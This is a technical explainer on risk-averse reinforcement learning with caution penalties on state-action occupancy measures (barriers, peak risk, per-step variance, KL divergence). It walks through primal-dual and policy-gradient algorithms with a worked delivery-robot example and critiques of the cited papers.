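Zhang and colleagues measure risk on state-action occupancy instead of the return partly for computational reasons. They argue that the usual remedies for time-inconsistency, such as modified dynamic programming or a direct search over policies, don't reach near-optimal policies in polynomial time even when there are finitely many states. When the caution function is convex, standard methods solve the problem efficiently. They also wanted to describe long-run behaviour that no sum of rewards can express, such as exposure to whichever danger is worst.

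Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989) had already penalised a curved function of the occupancy measure in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*. They subtracted a penalty for variability in the stream of rewards and optimised over "state-action frequencies", an earlier name for occupancy measures. Zhang and colleagues left the choice of penalty open and gave four families of examples.

| Caution function | Formula for $\rho(d)$ | Shape | What the designer supplies |
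|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | $-\log(\delta-\text{danger exposure})$ | convex | a danger set and a limit $\delta$ |
| Peak risk | $\max_j f_j(d)$ | convex if every $f_j$ is | several danger sets or task rewards |
| Per-step variance | $\langle d,r^2\rangle-\langle d,r\rangle^2$ | concave | nothing beyond the reward |
| KL divergence | $\sum_{s,a} d\,\log(d/\bar d)$ | convex | a trusted occupancy measure $\bar d$ |

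In the journal version of June 2021, Zhang and colleagues report experiments with the variance and the KL divergence.

### Barriers

Suppose the robot may spend at most a share $\delta$ of its time in danger. Zhang and colleagues write the rule in terms of the safe states, which must take up more than $1-\delta$ of the time. The safe and dangerous shares sum to 1, so their penalty is the same as

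$$\rho(d) = -\log(\delta-\text{danger exposure}).$$

The penalty grows without limit as the exposure approaches $\delta$. It is convex because the exposure is linear in $d$ and the negative logarithm is convex.

With $\delta=0.2$, the delivery robot maximises $0.6+0.4p+c\log(0.2-p)$. Raising $p$ earns reward at a rate of 0.4 and adds to the penalty at a rate of $c/(0.2-p)$. The two rates are equal at

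$$p = 0.2-2.5c.$$

At $c=0.02$ the robot takes the wet route on 15 per cent of trips and earns 0.66 per step. At $c=0.04$ it takes the wet route on 10 per cent of trips and earns 0.64. From $c=0.08$ upwards it never takes the wet route.

Zhang and colleagues also use barriers for an agent with several tasks, each with its own reward $r_j$ and minimum expected return $b_j$. The penalty is then $-\sum_j\log(\langle\lambda,r_j\rangle-b_j)$. They remark that the optimal policy meets all the requirements "for large enough penalty c". Zhang, Bedi and colleagues repeat the remark in a shorter companion paper, *Beyond Cumulative Returns via Reinforcement Learning over State-Action Occupancy Measures*.

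But any positive $c$, however small, rules out every policy that breaks a requirement. Breaking a requirement makes the argument of the logarithm negative, where the logarithm is undefined and the penalty is infinite by convention. The remark would be correct for a penalty that stays finite beyond the limit. With $c\max(0,\,p-0.2)$, for example, the robot respects the limit only if $c$ is at least 0.4.

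A larger $c$ in a barrier moves the policy further inside the limits. Suppose the robot must also earn at least 0.62 per step, which requires $p\ge0.05$. At $c=0.02$ it takes the wet route on about 16.5 per cent of trips. As $c$ grows, this share falls towards 12.5 per cent, halfway between the two limits. If the robot must instead earn at least 0.70, it needs $p\ge0.25$, which violates the danger limit, so no value of $c$ gives a policy that meets both requirements.

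A small $c$ gives up little reward. The best policy within the danger limit alone has $p=0.2$ and earns 0.68, so the barrier cost the robot 0.02 at $c=0.02$ and 0.04 at $c=0.04$. In general, with $m$ requirements, the cost is at most $mc$. To see why, let $g_j(d)$ be the margin by which $d$ meets requirement $j$, and let $d^*$ be the best occupancy measure under the barrier. A small move from $d^*$ towards any other $d$ that meets the requirements cannot improve the objective, so

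$$\langle d-d^*,\,r\rangle+c\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{g_j(d)-g_j(d^*)}{g_j(d^*)}\le 0.$$

Each fraction is at least $-1$ because $g_j(d)$ is not negative. Therefore $\langle d,r\rangle$ exceeds $\langle d^*,r\rangle$ by at most $mc$.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses the same kind of barrier with any positive weight. Its algorithm approaches the limits from the inside, so the policies it tries during training also meet the requirements. It is difficult to choose steps small enough to avoid crossing a limit but large enough to make progress.

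Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is less suited to barriers. It starts with equal occupancy everywhere. For the delivery robot, this means $p=0.5$, where the barrier with $\delta=0.2$ is undefined. Their convergence proof also assumes that the caution function's slope is bounded, but a barrier's slope grows without limit near $\delta$. They show how the peak risk and the KL divergence can satisfy this assumption, but they don't do so for barriers.

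The limit applies to discounted time. With $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that stays safe for 16 steps and then remains in danger forever has a danger exposure of $0.9^{16}\approx0.185$, which satisfies a limit of 0.2.

Measuring risk on the occupancy measure makes the problem easier to solve, but the agent can still have a reason to change its plan after a run starts. Suppose the robot starts half its runs in a building with no wet floors and half in the original building. Its danger exposure is then $p/2$, where $p$ is the share of wet trips in the original building. With $\delta=0.2$ and $c=0.02$, the best plan is $p=0.3$. If the robot starts in the original building and solves the problem again from there, the best plan becomes $p=0.15$. Zhang and colleagues' method fixes the policy at the start, so the robot keeps $p=0.3$.

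### Peak risk

A barrier on one danger set limits the total exposure to everything in the set. Peak risk instead keeps several concerns separate and penalises only the worst:

$$\rho(d)=\max_j f_j(d).$$

Each $f_j$ might be the exposure to a different danger set. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so this penalty keeps the cautious problem convex.

Suppose the delivery robot gains a third route, through a loading bay with forklifts, that earns 0.9. It takes the wet route on a share $p$ of trips and the loading bay on a share $q$. Its objective is

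$$0.6+0.4p+0.3q-c\max(p,q).$$

At $c=0.5$, always taking the dry route scores 0.60 and always taking the wet route scores 0.50. Splitting the trips evenly between the wet route and the loading bay gives the best possible score, $0.95-0.25=0.70$, but puts the robot in danger on every trip. This even split is optimal for every $c$ between 0.1 and 0.7, because dividing the trips between two dangers halves the larger of the two exposures.

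If the designer had put the wet floor and the loading bay in a single danger set, the penalty would be $c(p+q)$, and at $c=0.5$ the robot would always take the dry route. How the designer divides the dangers can therefore matter as much as $c$. Peak risk makes sense when each danger has its own tolerance, such as a radiation limit for each component of a machine, but it is a poor choice when any visit to a danger area can injure someone.

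Zhang and colleagues also apply peak risk to an agent with several tasks, where $f_j$ is the negative of the expected return on task $j$. The agent then has to raise the return on its worst task. (The preprint has a sign error in this formula, and as printed it would penalise the agent for improving its worst task.)

For example, a robot might earn 1 per hour of deliveries on a delivery task and 0.5 per hour of inspections on an inspection task. If only the worse result matters, the robot should spend a third of its time on deliveries, which earns it an average of 1/3 per hour on each task. If it always does the same job, its worse result is zero. The best split depends on the scales of the two rewards, so raising the inspection reward to 1 per hour would change the split to half and half, even though the jobs themselves stay the same.

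### Per-step variance

The designer doesn't have to mark any dangers to use the variance of the rewards. Pick a time step at random, with the usual discounted weights, and look at the reward there. If each state-action pair always pays the same reward, the variance of that reward is

$$\rho(d)=\langle d,r^2\rangle-\langle d,r\rangle^2.$$

If the rewards are random, the average squared reward of each state-action pair replaces $r^2$. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) introduced the variance of per-step rewards to reinforcement learning as "reward volatility" in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*. They had in mind investors who have to report profits and losses every day, for whom a stable year-end total doesn't make up for large swings during the year.

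Per-step variance can be large even when the return has no variance. The path in the first section, with $\gamma=0.9$, gives rewards of 0, then $-1$, then 1 at every later step. Its return is 7.2 in every run, but its per-step variance is $0.90-0.72^2\approx0.38$. If the reward in the final state rises from 1 to 2, the return is still certain, but the per-step variance rises to about 0.99. Luo and colleagues object to this because adding a constant to a certain reward shouldn't change what a risk-averse agent does.

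Bisi and colleagues see a benefit in the same property. In one of their examples, nothing is random and the agent chooses between two loops of alternating gains and losses. The losses are 1 on the first loop and 10 on the second. Both loops have zero return and zero return variance, but the per-step variance is a hundred times larger on the second. If the second loop has even a slightly higher return, an agent that penalises return variance always takes it, while one that penalises per-step variance may prefer the first.

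Both arguments seem right for different applications. Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, applies the long-run version of per-step variance to a wind farm with energy storage, where fluctuations in power output are themselves a problem because they can destabilise the grid. For the delivery robot, uneven rewards aren't a problem in themselves.

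#### The bound on return variance

Bisi and colleagues prove that the two variances are related in one direction. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $w_t=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ the weight of that step, and $m=\langle d,r\rangle$ the average reward. The weights sum to 1, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so in every run

$$\big((1-\gamma)G-m\big)^2=\Big(\sum_t w_t(r_t-m)\Big)^2\le\sum_t w_t(r_t-m)^2.$$

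Now average both sides over all runs. The left side becomes the variance of the normalised return $(1-\gamma)G$, and the right side becomes the per-step variance. Dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)\le\frac{\rho(d)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A policy with low per-step variance therefore cannot have high return variance, but the bound can be loose. If the delivery robot chooses its route by a coin toss before every trip, its per-step variance is 0.04. With $\gamma=0.9$, the variance of its normalised return is only about 0.002, because good and bad trips mostly cancel out. The two variances are equal when the reward never changes within a run, for example if the robot tosses a coin once at the start and keeps to the same route.

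Bisi and colleagues compared the two penalties on a simulated portfolio with a safe asset and a riskier one that could default and that the investor couldn't sell early. Penalising per-step variance gave almost the same trade-off between expected return and return variance as a method that penalised return variance directly, and it also gave lower per-step variance. This is encouraging for using per-step variance as a substitute, but the result comes from only one task.

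Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) also use per-step variance as a substitute for return variance in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They acknowledge that the policy with the lowest per-step variance need not have the lowest return variance. They use it because the updates then involve squared rewards, which are less noisy than squared returns.

#### A concave penalty

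Per-step variance is concave in $d$, because it is a linear term minus a square. Subtracting it from the expected reward makes the objective convex, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners of the set of achievable occupancy measures come from deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. Xia proves the same result for the long-run average reward minus a multiple of its variance. Altman and Shwartz (1991) had shown in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* that, under certain conditions, the extreme points of the set of long-run frequencies come from deterministic policies even with infinitely many states.

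For the delivery robot, the objective is

$$0.6+0.4p-0.16\,c\,p(1-p).$$

It equals 0.6 at $p=0$ and 1 at $p=1$, whatever the value of $c$. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the penalty only lowers it, so the robot always takes the wet route. Because constant danger has no variance, a penalty on uneven rewards can even encourage the robot to make its behaviour uniformly dangerous.

Concavity also makes the problem harder to solve. At $c=5$, the robot's objective falls until $p=0.25$ and then rises. A method that only makes small improvements moves to the dry route if it starts below 0.25 and to the wet route if it starts above, so whether the robot avoids the wet floor depends on where training begins. Checking every corner is impractical, since 100 states with four actions each have $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$.

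The difficulty is smaller than that number suggests. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson use the identity $m^2=\max_y(2ym-y^2)$ to rewrite the objective as

$$\max_y\Big\{\langle d,\;r-cr^2+2cyr\rangle-cy^2\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $y$, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a different reward. Their method alternates between setting $y$ to the current average reward and solving that problem. It can still get stuck. At $c=5$, a robot that starts on the dry route sets $y=0.6$, and the modified rewards are 2.4 for dry and 2 for wet, so it stays on the dry route. But $y$ is a single number, so for a small problem a designer can try a fine grid of values and keep the best policy.

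In the companion paper, Zhang, Bedi and colleagues require $\rho$ to be convex, and they replace the variance with a substitute. They fix a distribution $\mu$ in advance and average the squared distance between each reward and the agent's mean reward under $\mu$ instead of $d$. The result is convex, but it no longer measures how uneven the agent's rewards are. Completing the square in their formula gives

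$$\rho(d)=\big(\langle d,r\rangle-\langle\mu,r\rangle\big)^2+\text{a constant}.$$

This penalises the agent when its average reward is higher or lower than that of $\mu$. Two policies with the same average reward get the same penalty, even if rewards are steady under one and vary widely under the other.

### Divergence from trusted behaviour

Sometimes a designer cannot list the dangers but does have examples of acceptable behaviour, perhaps from human drivers or an older controller. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating an occupancy measure $\bar d$ from these demonstrations and penalising the KL divergence from it:

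$$\rho(d)=\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,\bar d)=\sum_{s,a}\big[\log d(s,a)-\log\bar d(s,a)\big]\,d(s,a).$$

The divergence is convex in $d$, zero when $d=\bar d$, and positive otherwise. The penalty is especially large when the agent often does something rare in the demonstrations.

Suppose experienced staff take the wet route on 10 per cent of trips. The robot then maximises

$$0.6+0.4p-c\Big[p\log\frac{p}{0.1}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.9}\Big].$$

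Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.4/c}.$$

The robot multiplies the odds in the demonstrations by $\exp(\text{extra reward}/c)$. At $c=0.4$ the wet share rises from 0.10 to about 0.23, and the robot earns about 0.69 per step. At $c=0.2$ the wet share is about 0.45 and the earnings are about 0.78. At $c=0.1$ the wet share is about 0.86, so most of the staff's caution is gone.

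The penalty doesn't depend on which actions are dangerous. A robot that never takes the wet route also departs from the demonstrations, with a divergence of $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$. Even if the wet route earned no more reward than the dry one, the robot would take it on 10 per cent of trips, because it copies the risks the staff took as well as their good habits.

Gaps in the demonstrations cause the opposite problem. If $\bar d$ is zero for some state-action pair, any use of that pair makes the divergence infinite, so the agent avoids it at every positive $c$. This happens whether staff avoided the action for good reason or the dataset was just too small to include it.

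To keep the slope of the penalty bounded, Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit, which can be as small as $10^{-15}$, on every entry of $\bar d$ and $d$. The ban then depends on $c$. If the trusted wet share is $10^{-15}$, the robot almost never takes the wet route at $c=0.4$. But at $c=0.01$ the exponential is about $2\times10^{17}$, and the robot takes the wet route on more than 99 per cent of trips.

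When demonstrations record where people went but not what they did there, Zhang and colleagues add up the occupancy over actions and compare only the time spent in each state. This version has no effect on the delivery robot, because the model has a single state and the robot spends all its time there. For this version to have an effect, the designer would have to model the wet corridor as a separate state.

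They also mention other convex distances, including total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two occupancy measures. For the delivery robot this is $|p-0.1|$. The robot keeps exactly to the staff's 10 per cent if $c$ is above 0.4 and always takes the wet route if $c$ is below 0.4.

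## Solving the cautious problem, and the first experiments

For the delivery robot, setting one derivative to zero gives the best policy. A problem with hundreds of states needs an algorithm, and the designer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities in the flow constraints. Zhang and colleagues assume the designer instead has a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state and reward. Their algorithm learns a cautious policy from one such sample at a time.

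### Prices for breaking the flow constraints

The algorithm gives each state $s'$ a price $v(s')$ and adds the flow constraints to the objective:

$$L(v,\lambda)=\langle\lambda,r\rangle-c\,\rho(\lambda)+\sum_{s'}v(s')\Big[\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\lambda(s,a)-\sum_a\lambda(s',a)\Big].$$

The bracket is the flow into a state minus the flow out of it, which is zero for any achievable occupancy measure. We can treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses $\lambda$ to maximize $L$ and an opponent chooses $v$ to minimize it. If the flows at a state don't balance, the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising $v$ at that state when more flows out than in, or lowering it when more flows in than out. So the first player has to choose an achievable occupancy measure. When $\rho$ is convex, the solution is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing their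 choice alone.

Without caution, the prices at the saddle point are the optimal values $V(s)$ from the first section. With caution, they satisfy a similar equation for every state-action pair that the optimal policy uses:

$$v(s)=r(s,a)-c\,\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The caution function penalizes each state-action pair at a rate $\partial\rho/\partial\lambda(s,a)$ that depends on the agent's overall behaviour. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and these rates are at most $\sigma$ in absolute value, then the optimal dual variables are at most $(1+c\sigma)/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. The algorithm keeps its dual variables within twice that range.

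### The algorithm

The algorithm begins with equal occupancy for all pairs and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a state-action pair $(s,a)$ from a distribution $\zeta$, which is the current occupancy measure mixed with a small uniform part. The uniform part ensures that the algorithm keeps trying every pair.
2. The simulator returns a next state $s'$ and a reward $\hat r$.
3. The algorithm raises the price of $s$, lowers the price of $s'$, and lowers the price of a randomly drawn start state. On average, this raises the price of any state with more outflow than inflow.
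4. It multiplies every entry of $\lambda$ by an exponential factor and rescales the result to sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With step size $\beta$, the factor in step 4 is $e^{\beta g(s,a)}$. For pairs that the algorithm didn't draw, $g=-c\,\partial\rho/\partial\lambda$. The drawn pair has the extra term

$$\frac{\hat r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)-M_1}{\zeta(s,a)}.$$

The first three terms of the numerator measure how much better the transition turned out than the multiplier for $s$ implied. The constant $M_1=4(1+c\sigma)/(1-\gamma)$ makes the whole expression negative, as the convergence proof requires. A drawn pair therefore always loses occupancy from this term, but it loses less if the result was good. Dividing by $\zeta$ corrects for the algorithm drawing some pairs more often than others, so $M_1$ has the same average effect on every pair, and the rescaling removes that effect.

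The algorithm outputs the average of $\lambda$ over all iterations, and the designer recovers the policy from this average. The convergence proof applies only to the average. Single iterates are noisy, and in such a game they can circle the saddle point without converging to it.

The delivery robot example shows the effect of the multiplicative step. Here the KL penalty has $c=0.4$, staff choose the wet route on 10 per cent of trips, and the updates use exact averages instead of samples. With a single state, the dual variable affects both routes equally and drops out. At $p=0.5$ the wet route's reward is 0.4 higher than the dry one's, but its marginal penalty is 0.88 higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the first step therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the wet route by $e^{-0.24}$. The wet share falls to 0.44, then to 0.39, and after ten steps to about 0.26, approaching the optimum of 0.23 found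 in the previous section.

### How many samples the algorithm needs

Let $|S|$ and $|A|$ be the numbers of states and actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best objective value, on average, after a number of samples of order

$$\frac{|S||A|\log(|S||A|)\,(1+2c\sigma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}.$$

For 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=1$, this is about $2.4\times10^7$ samples without caution, and nine times as many at $c\sigma=1$. The return can be at most 10, so $\epsilon=1$ allows an error of up to a tenth of that maximum. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes a hundred times as many samples.

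These figures leave out the constant factor, which is large. One term in the proof has a coefficient of 128, and the number of samples grows with the square of such coefficients. Carrying all the constants through gives about $4\times10^{11}$ samples for the example without caution. The appendix also ends with $1+c\sigma$ where the theorem has $1+2c\sigma$, so the increase at $c\sigma=1$ would be fourfold instead of ninefold. The useful part of the result is that the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, which matches the best possible dependence for risk-neutral learning.

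The averaged occupancy measure may also break the flow constraints slightly. Zhang and colleagues bound the total violation by $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/(1+c\sigma)$, which is at most 0.1 in the example. An error of that size can make the recovered policy's danger exposure up to 0.05 higher than the value computed from the algorithm's output. A designer who needs to keep the exposure below 0.2 should therefore run the policy and measure its exposure.

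The bound requires $\rho$ to be convex with a slope of at most $\sigma$. As the previous section explained, barriers break the slope condition and per-step variance isn't convex. Peak risk over danger exposures satisfies both conditions. It has a kink where two dangers are equally bad, but the algorithm can use the slope for either danger. The KL divergence satisfies both conditions once the designer sets a lower limit on the occupancies. With a limit of $10^{-15}$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $\sigma$ is about 3.6. At $c=1$ in the paper's units (0.1 in the robot's), the bound is about 66 times larger than without caution.

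When the caution function is the KL divergence, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the expected divergence between the output and the optimal occupancy measure is at most $\epsilon/c$. For other caution functions, the guarantee covers only the objective value, so two runs could produce quite different policies with nearly the same objective value.

### Alternating steps for variance

To handle variance, Zhang and colleagues add a second distribution $q$ that serves as an approximate copy of $d$. They maximise

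$$\langle\lambda,r\rangle-c\Big[\langle d,r\rangle^2-2\langle q,r\rangle\langle d,r\rangle+\langle q,r^2\rangle\Big]-\frac M2\|q-d\|^2.$$

When $q=d$, the bracket equals the per-step variance and the last term vanishes. For a fixed $q$, the problem is concave in $\lambda$, so the algorithm above can solve it. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best $q$ has a closed form. The method alternates between updating $\lambda$ and $q$, then returns one of its iterates at random.

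The guarantee is much weaker than in the convex case. The method reaches an approximately stationary point, where small changes to $\lambda$ or $q$ no longer help much, but a very different policy may be far better. For the delivery robot at $c=5$ and $M=10$, with rewards measured per step, a run that starts on the dry route ends with about 2 per cent wet trips and a score of about 0.6. Always taking the wet route would score 1. (In this case the failure happens to keep people safe.)

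In addition, the stationary point is that of the modified objective, which is close to the original only when $M$ is large, and a larger $M$ requires more samples. With 400 state-action pairs, $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on the remaining slope is smallest at about $M=400$. At that value, each round needs around 1,600 times as many samples as a risk-neutral problem, again up to a constant.

### The grid experiments

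Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with four actions. The agent moves in the chosen direction with a fixed probability and otherwise slips sideways.

In the variance experiment, two routes lead from the start to the goal, and one passes close to squares with strongly negative rewards. The risk-neutral agent went near these squares, while the cautious agent avoided them. Over 100 simulated trajectories, the two agents had similar average returns, but the cautious agent's returns had lower variance. The penalty was on per-step variance, so this is some evidence that reducing per-step variance can also reduce the variance of the return.

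The evidence is limited, though. The experiment covers only one maze, and a variance estimated from 100 runs typically has an error of about 14 per cent if the returns are roughly normal. The shorter companion paper describes the experiment in almost the same words but doesn't make clear whether Zhang and colleagues used the true per-step variance or the convex substitute, which doesn't measure how uneven the rewards are.

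The KL experiment begins with a risk-neutral agent trained on a grid where the reward is $-5$ in a dark region, 0.3 on the lighter squares and 1 at the goal. Its occupancy measure then becomes the trusted one for a second task, where the reward in the dark region is 0 and the probability of moving in the chosen direction is 0.6 instead of 0.4. The agent with the KL penalty still avoided the dark region, while a new risk-neutral agent didn't. The cautious agent also learned faster, although the iteration count excludes the first agent's training.

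The plots cover 100,000 iterations for this experiment and 50 million for the variance experiment. For a grid of this size with $\gamma=0.9$, the theoretical bound gives no useful guarantee after 100,000 samples, so in practice the algorithm can do much better than the worst case.

#### Safety or outdated fear

Zhang and colleagues compare the second result to fear conditioning in mice, which refuse to eat from an electrified food supply even after the current is off. They present this as a benefit because the agent keeps a lesson from the past, but the dark region is harmless in the new task.

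There is a reasonable case for keeping the old caution. Forgetting the old penalty immediately would be reckless if a designer had changed the reward by mistake, or if the danger were real but too rare to appear in the new samples.

The experiment doesn't really test this, because the new task's rewards also favor the old habit of avoiding the region. The region gives a reward of 0, while the lighter squares give 0.3. A better test would give the region a higher reward than its surroundings.

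The KL formula from the previous section gives a rough prediction. Suppose the trusted policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time on an option whose reward per step is now 0.2 higher than the alternative's. In the one-state model, the agent chooses this option 0.7 per cent of the time at $c=0.1$ and 96 per cent at $c=0.02$.

More experience wouldn't change either figure. The KL penalty stays the same after a million safe visits unless the designer lowers $c$ or updates the trusted occupancy measure, whereas a statistician's prior belief loses influence as data accumulate. The agent's behaviour therefore looks more like a fixed habit than a judgement about risk, and it protects people only while it suits the environment.

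### Policy gradients and the shadow reward

The primal-dual algorithm stores a number for every state-action pair. In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, extend this approach to any concave function $F$ of the occupancy measure. For the cautious objective $F(d)=\langle d,r\rangle-c\rho(d)$, the chain rule gives

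$$\nabla_\theta F=\sum_{s,a}z(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta d(s,a),\qquad z(s,a)=r(s,a)-c\,\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial d(s,a)}.$$

If we hold $z$ at its current value, the sum is the gradient of $\langle d,z\rangle$, the expected reward when each state-action pair has reward $z(s,a)$. An ordinary policy-gradient method can therefore find this gradient once it has $z$. *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls $z$ the *shadow reward*. The same adjusted reward determines the dual variables in the primal-dual algorithm.

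For the delivery robot with $\delta=0.2$ and $c=0.02$, the barrier's slope is $1/(0.2-p)$, so the wet route has a shadow reward of $1-0.02/(0.2-p)$. The dry route keeps its reward of 0.6.

| Wet share $p$ | Penalty on the wet route | Shadow reward, wet | Shadow reward, dry | Best small change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | more wet trips |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
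| 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | fewer wet trips |

At the barrier solution $p=0.15$, the penalty is $0.02/0.05=0.4$, which exactly cancels the wet route's advantage. Every policy therefore scores 0.6 under the final shadow reward, including one that always takes the wet route. So the designer can't just compute that reward and give it to an ordinary agent. Training has to update the shadow reward as the policy changes.

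#### When small steps reach the best policy

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues prove that, for policies stored as tables, a gradient method won't get stuck at a suboptimal policy, even though the cautious objective isn't concave in the policy. If a better occupancy measure exists, moving a little towards it improves the objective because $F$ is concave. The proof assumes that runs can start in every state, which makes each occupancy measure correspond to exactly one policy, so a small change to the policy achieves the same improvement. With exact gradients and a suitable step size, the remaining gap after $t$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. It shrinks exponentially if $F$ is strongly concave, as it can be with a KL penalty.

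The condition on starting states is important because without it the gradient can be zero at one of the worst possible policies. In the vault example from the first section, the agent must go forward at two junctions to reach the vault. Suppose its policy is to leave at both. Going forward slightly more often at the first junction gains nothing, because the agent then leaves at the second. Changing the policy at the second junction gains nothing either, because the agent never gets there. If some runs start at the second junction, going forward there leads to reward, and the agent can learn the whole route.

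The speed guarantee also weakens when runs rarely start in states that the best policy visits often. The bound scales with the square of the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often runs start there, so a ratio of 100 makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

#### Estimating the shadow reward

The slope of $\rho$ depends on the occupancy measure, which the agent has to estimate. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues avoid estimating it directly, because estimates of distributions over large spaces improve very slowly. They use the fact that a concave function is the lowest of all the straight-line functions that lie above it:

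$$F(d)=\min_z\big\{\langle d,z\rangle-F^*(z)\big\},\qquad F^*(z)=\min_d\big\{\langle d,z\rangle-F(d)\big\}.$$

The best $z$ in the first formula is the shadow reward at $d$. The average return in sampled runs is enough to estimate $\langle d,z\rangle$ for any $z$, so the method can search for $z$ without first building a table of occupancies. Under the paper's assumptions, the typical error in the gradient after $n$ runs is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

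One experiment tested a logarithmic barrier on Frozen Lake, a small grid game, after adding some costly squares. The agent without a penalty earned the most reward and hit the costly squares most often. Of the penalty weights 1, 2 and 4, the largest gave the lowest cost and the lowest reward, which is the trade-off the barrier formula predicts. The error theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic barrier, because it assumes that $F$ is defined everywhere and has a bounded slope.

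*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) gives a simpler rule. The benefit of choosing action $a$ more often in state $s$ is the occupancy of $s$ times the expected return, measured in shadow rewards, after taking $a$ there. Most later methods estimate the occupancy measure, compute the shadow reward from it, and apply a similar rule.

### Changing the plan midway

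Zhang and colleagues write that caution avoids "the computational challenges of time-inconsistency". This is correct for the computation, but an agent that replans can still change its plan. In the two-building example from the previous section, replanning made the robot more cautious. Replanning can also make the robot exceed its danger limit.

Suppose the delivery robot must cross a wet lobby, which takes one step, before it begins choosing between the two routes. With $\gamma=0.9$, the lobby adds 0.1 to its danger exposure, and the total is $0.1+0.9p$. At $\delta=0.2$ and $c=0.02$, the best plan takes the wet route on about 5.6 per cent of trips. If the robot solves the problem again after the lobby, the lobby's exposure no longer counts, and the new plan takes the wet route on 15 per cent of trips. The robot's exposure measured from the start is then 0.235, which is above the limit.

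The robot can avoid this by keeping its original policy. It could also keep the original shadow reward, under which the wet and dry routes are tied after the lobby, so it would gain nothing by changing the plan. Or it could record past exposure in the state, though this makes the problem larger. Engineers who retrain or replan while a system is running need one of these safeguards, because the cautious objective doesn't provide one.

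### Large state spaces

The shadow reward is harder to estimate for some caution functions than for others. For a barrier on danger exposure, the agent needs only its current exposure, which it can estimate by averaging over runs. For peak risk, it needs its exposure to each danger set, and for per-step variance, it needs only the average reward. For the KL divergence, it needs the occupancy of each state-action pair it encounters, which is difficult to estimate when there are millions of pairs.

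Earlier methods counted visits, which doesn't work with continuous measurements such as position and speed because an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. In *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues instead fit a probability model to the visited states. The model could be a neural network, trained by choosing the parameters that make the observed states most likely. The agent multiplies the modelled probability of a state by $\pi(a\mid s)$, which it already knows, to get the occupancy of the state-action pair. It then computes the shadow reward for the pairs in its sampled runs and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

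The error in the fitted occupancy measure depends on the number of model parameters instead of the number of states. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) had already replaced counting with least-squares regression. Barakat and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood is better suited to large problems. They tested their method on learning from demonstrations, with both discrete and continuous states, and found that it scaled better than counting.

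Their guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true occupancy measure well. It also measures the total error over all states, which can hide large relative errors in rare ones. If the agent spends 0.1 per cent of its time in a dangerous state and the model estimates 0.001 per cent, this adds little to the total error. But the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the occupancy, so the shadow reward there is wrong by $c\log 100\approx4.6c$. Such errors are most likely in states that a cautious agent seldom visits.

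*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) removes the need for a simulator that can start from any state. The agent learns from complete runs of fixed length and has to find unfamiliar states by itself, so the algorithm adds a bonus for actions with uncertain results. In the main setting, each state and each state-action pair has a short list of known features, and an unknown matrix determines the transition probabilities from them. With 20 features for each state and 20 for each state-action pair, the agent has to learn the matrix's 400 entries, however many states there are.

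The basic version collects new runs for every policy update and needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ runs to reach error $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. A second version reuses runs from earlier policies and needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$, so halving the error takes four times as many, but it has an additional error that depends on how well the chosen class of policies can represent each update. Both rates match known results for ordinary rewards with the same kind of approximation.

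The theory excludes several caution functions, however. Lin and colleagues require the objective to be concave and smooth, with a bounded slope, and to be a sum of separate functions, one for each time step. A state-action pair's shadow reward must depend only on the occupancy of that pair or of a small number of others. A KL penalty meets these conditions if the designer smooths the logarithm near zero. Peak risk fails because it has kinks, and per-step variance fails because it makes the objective non-concave.

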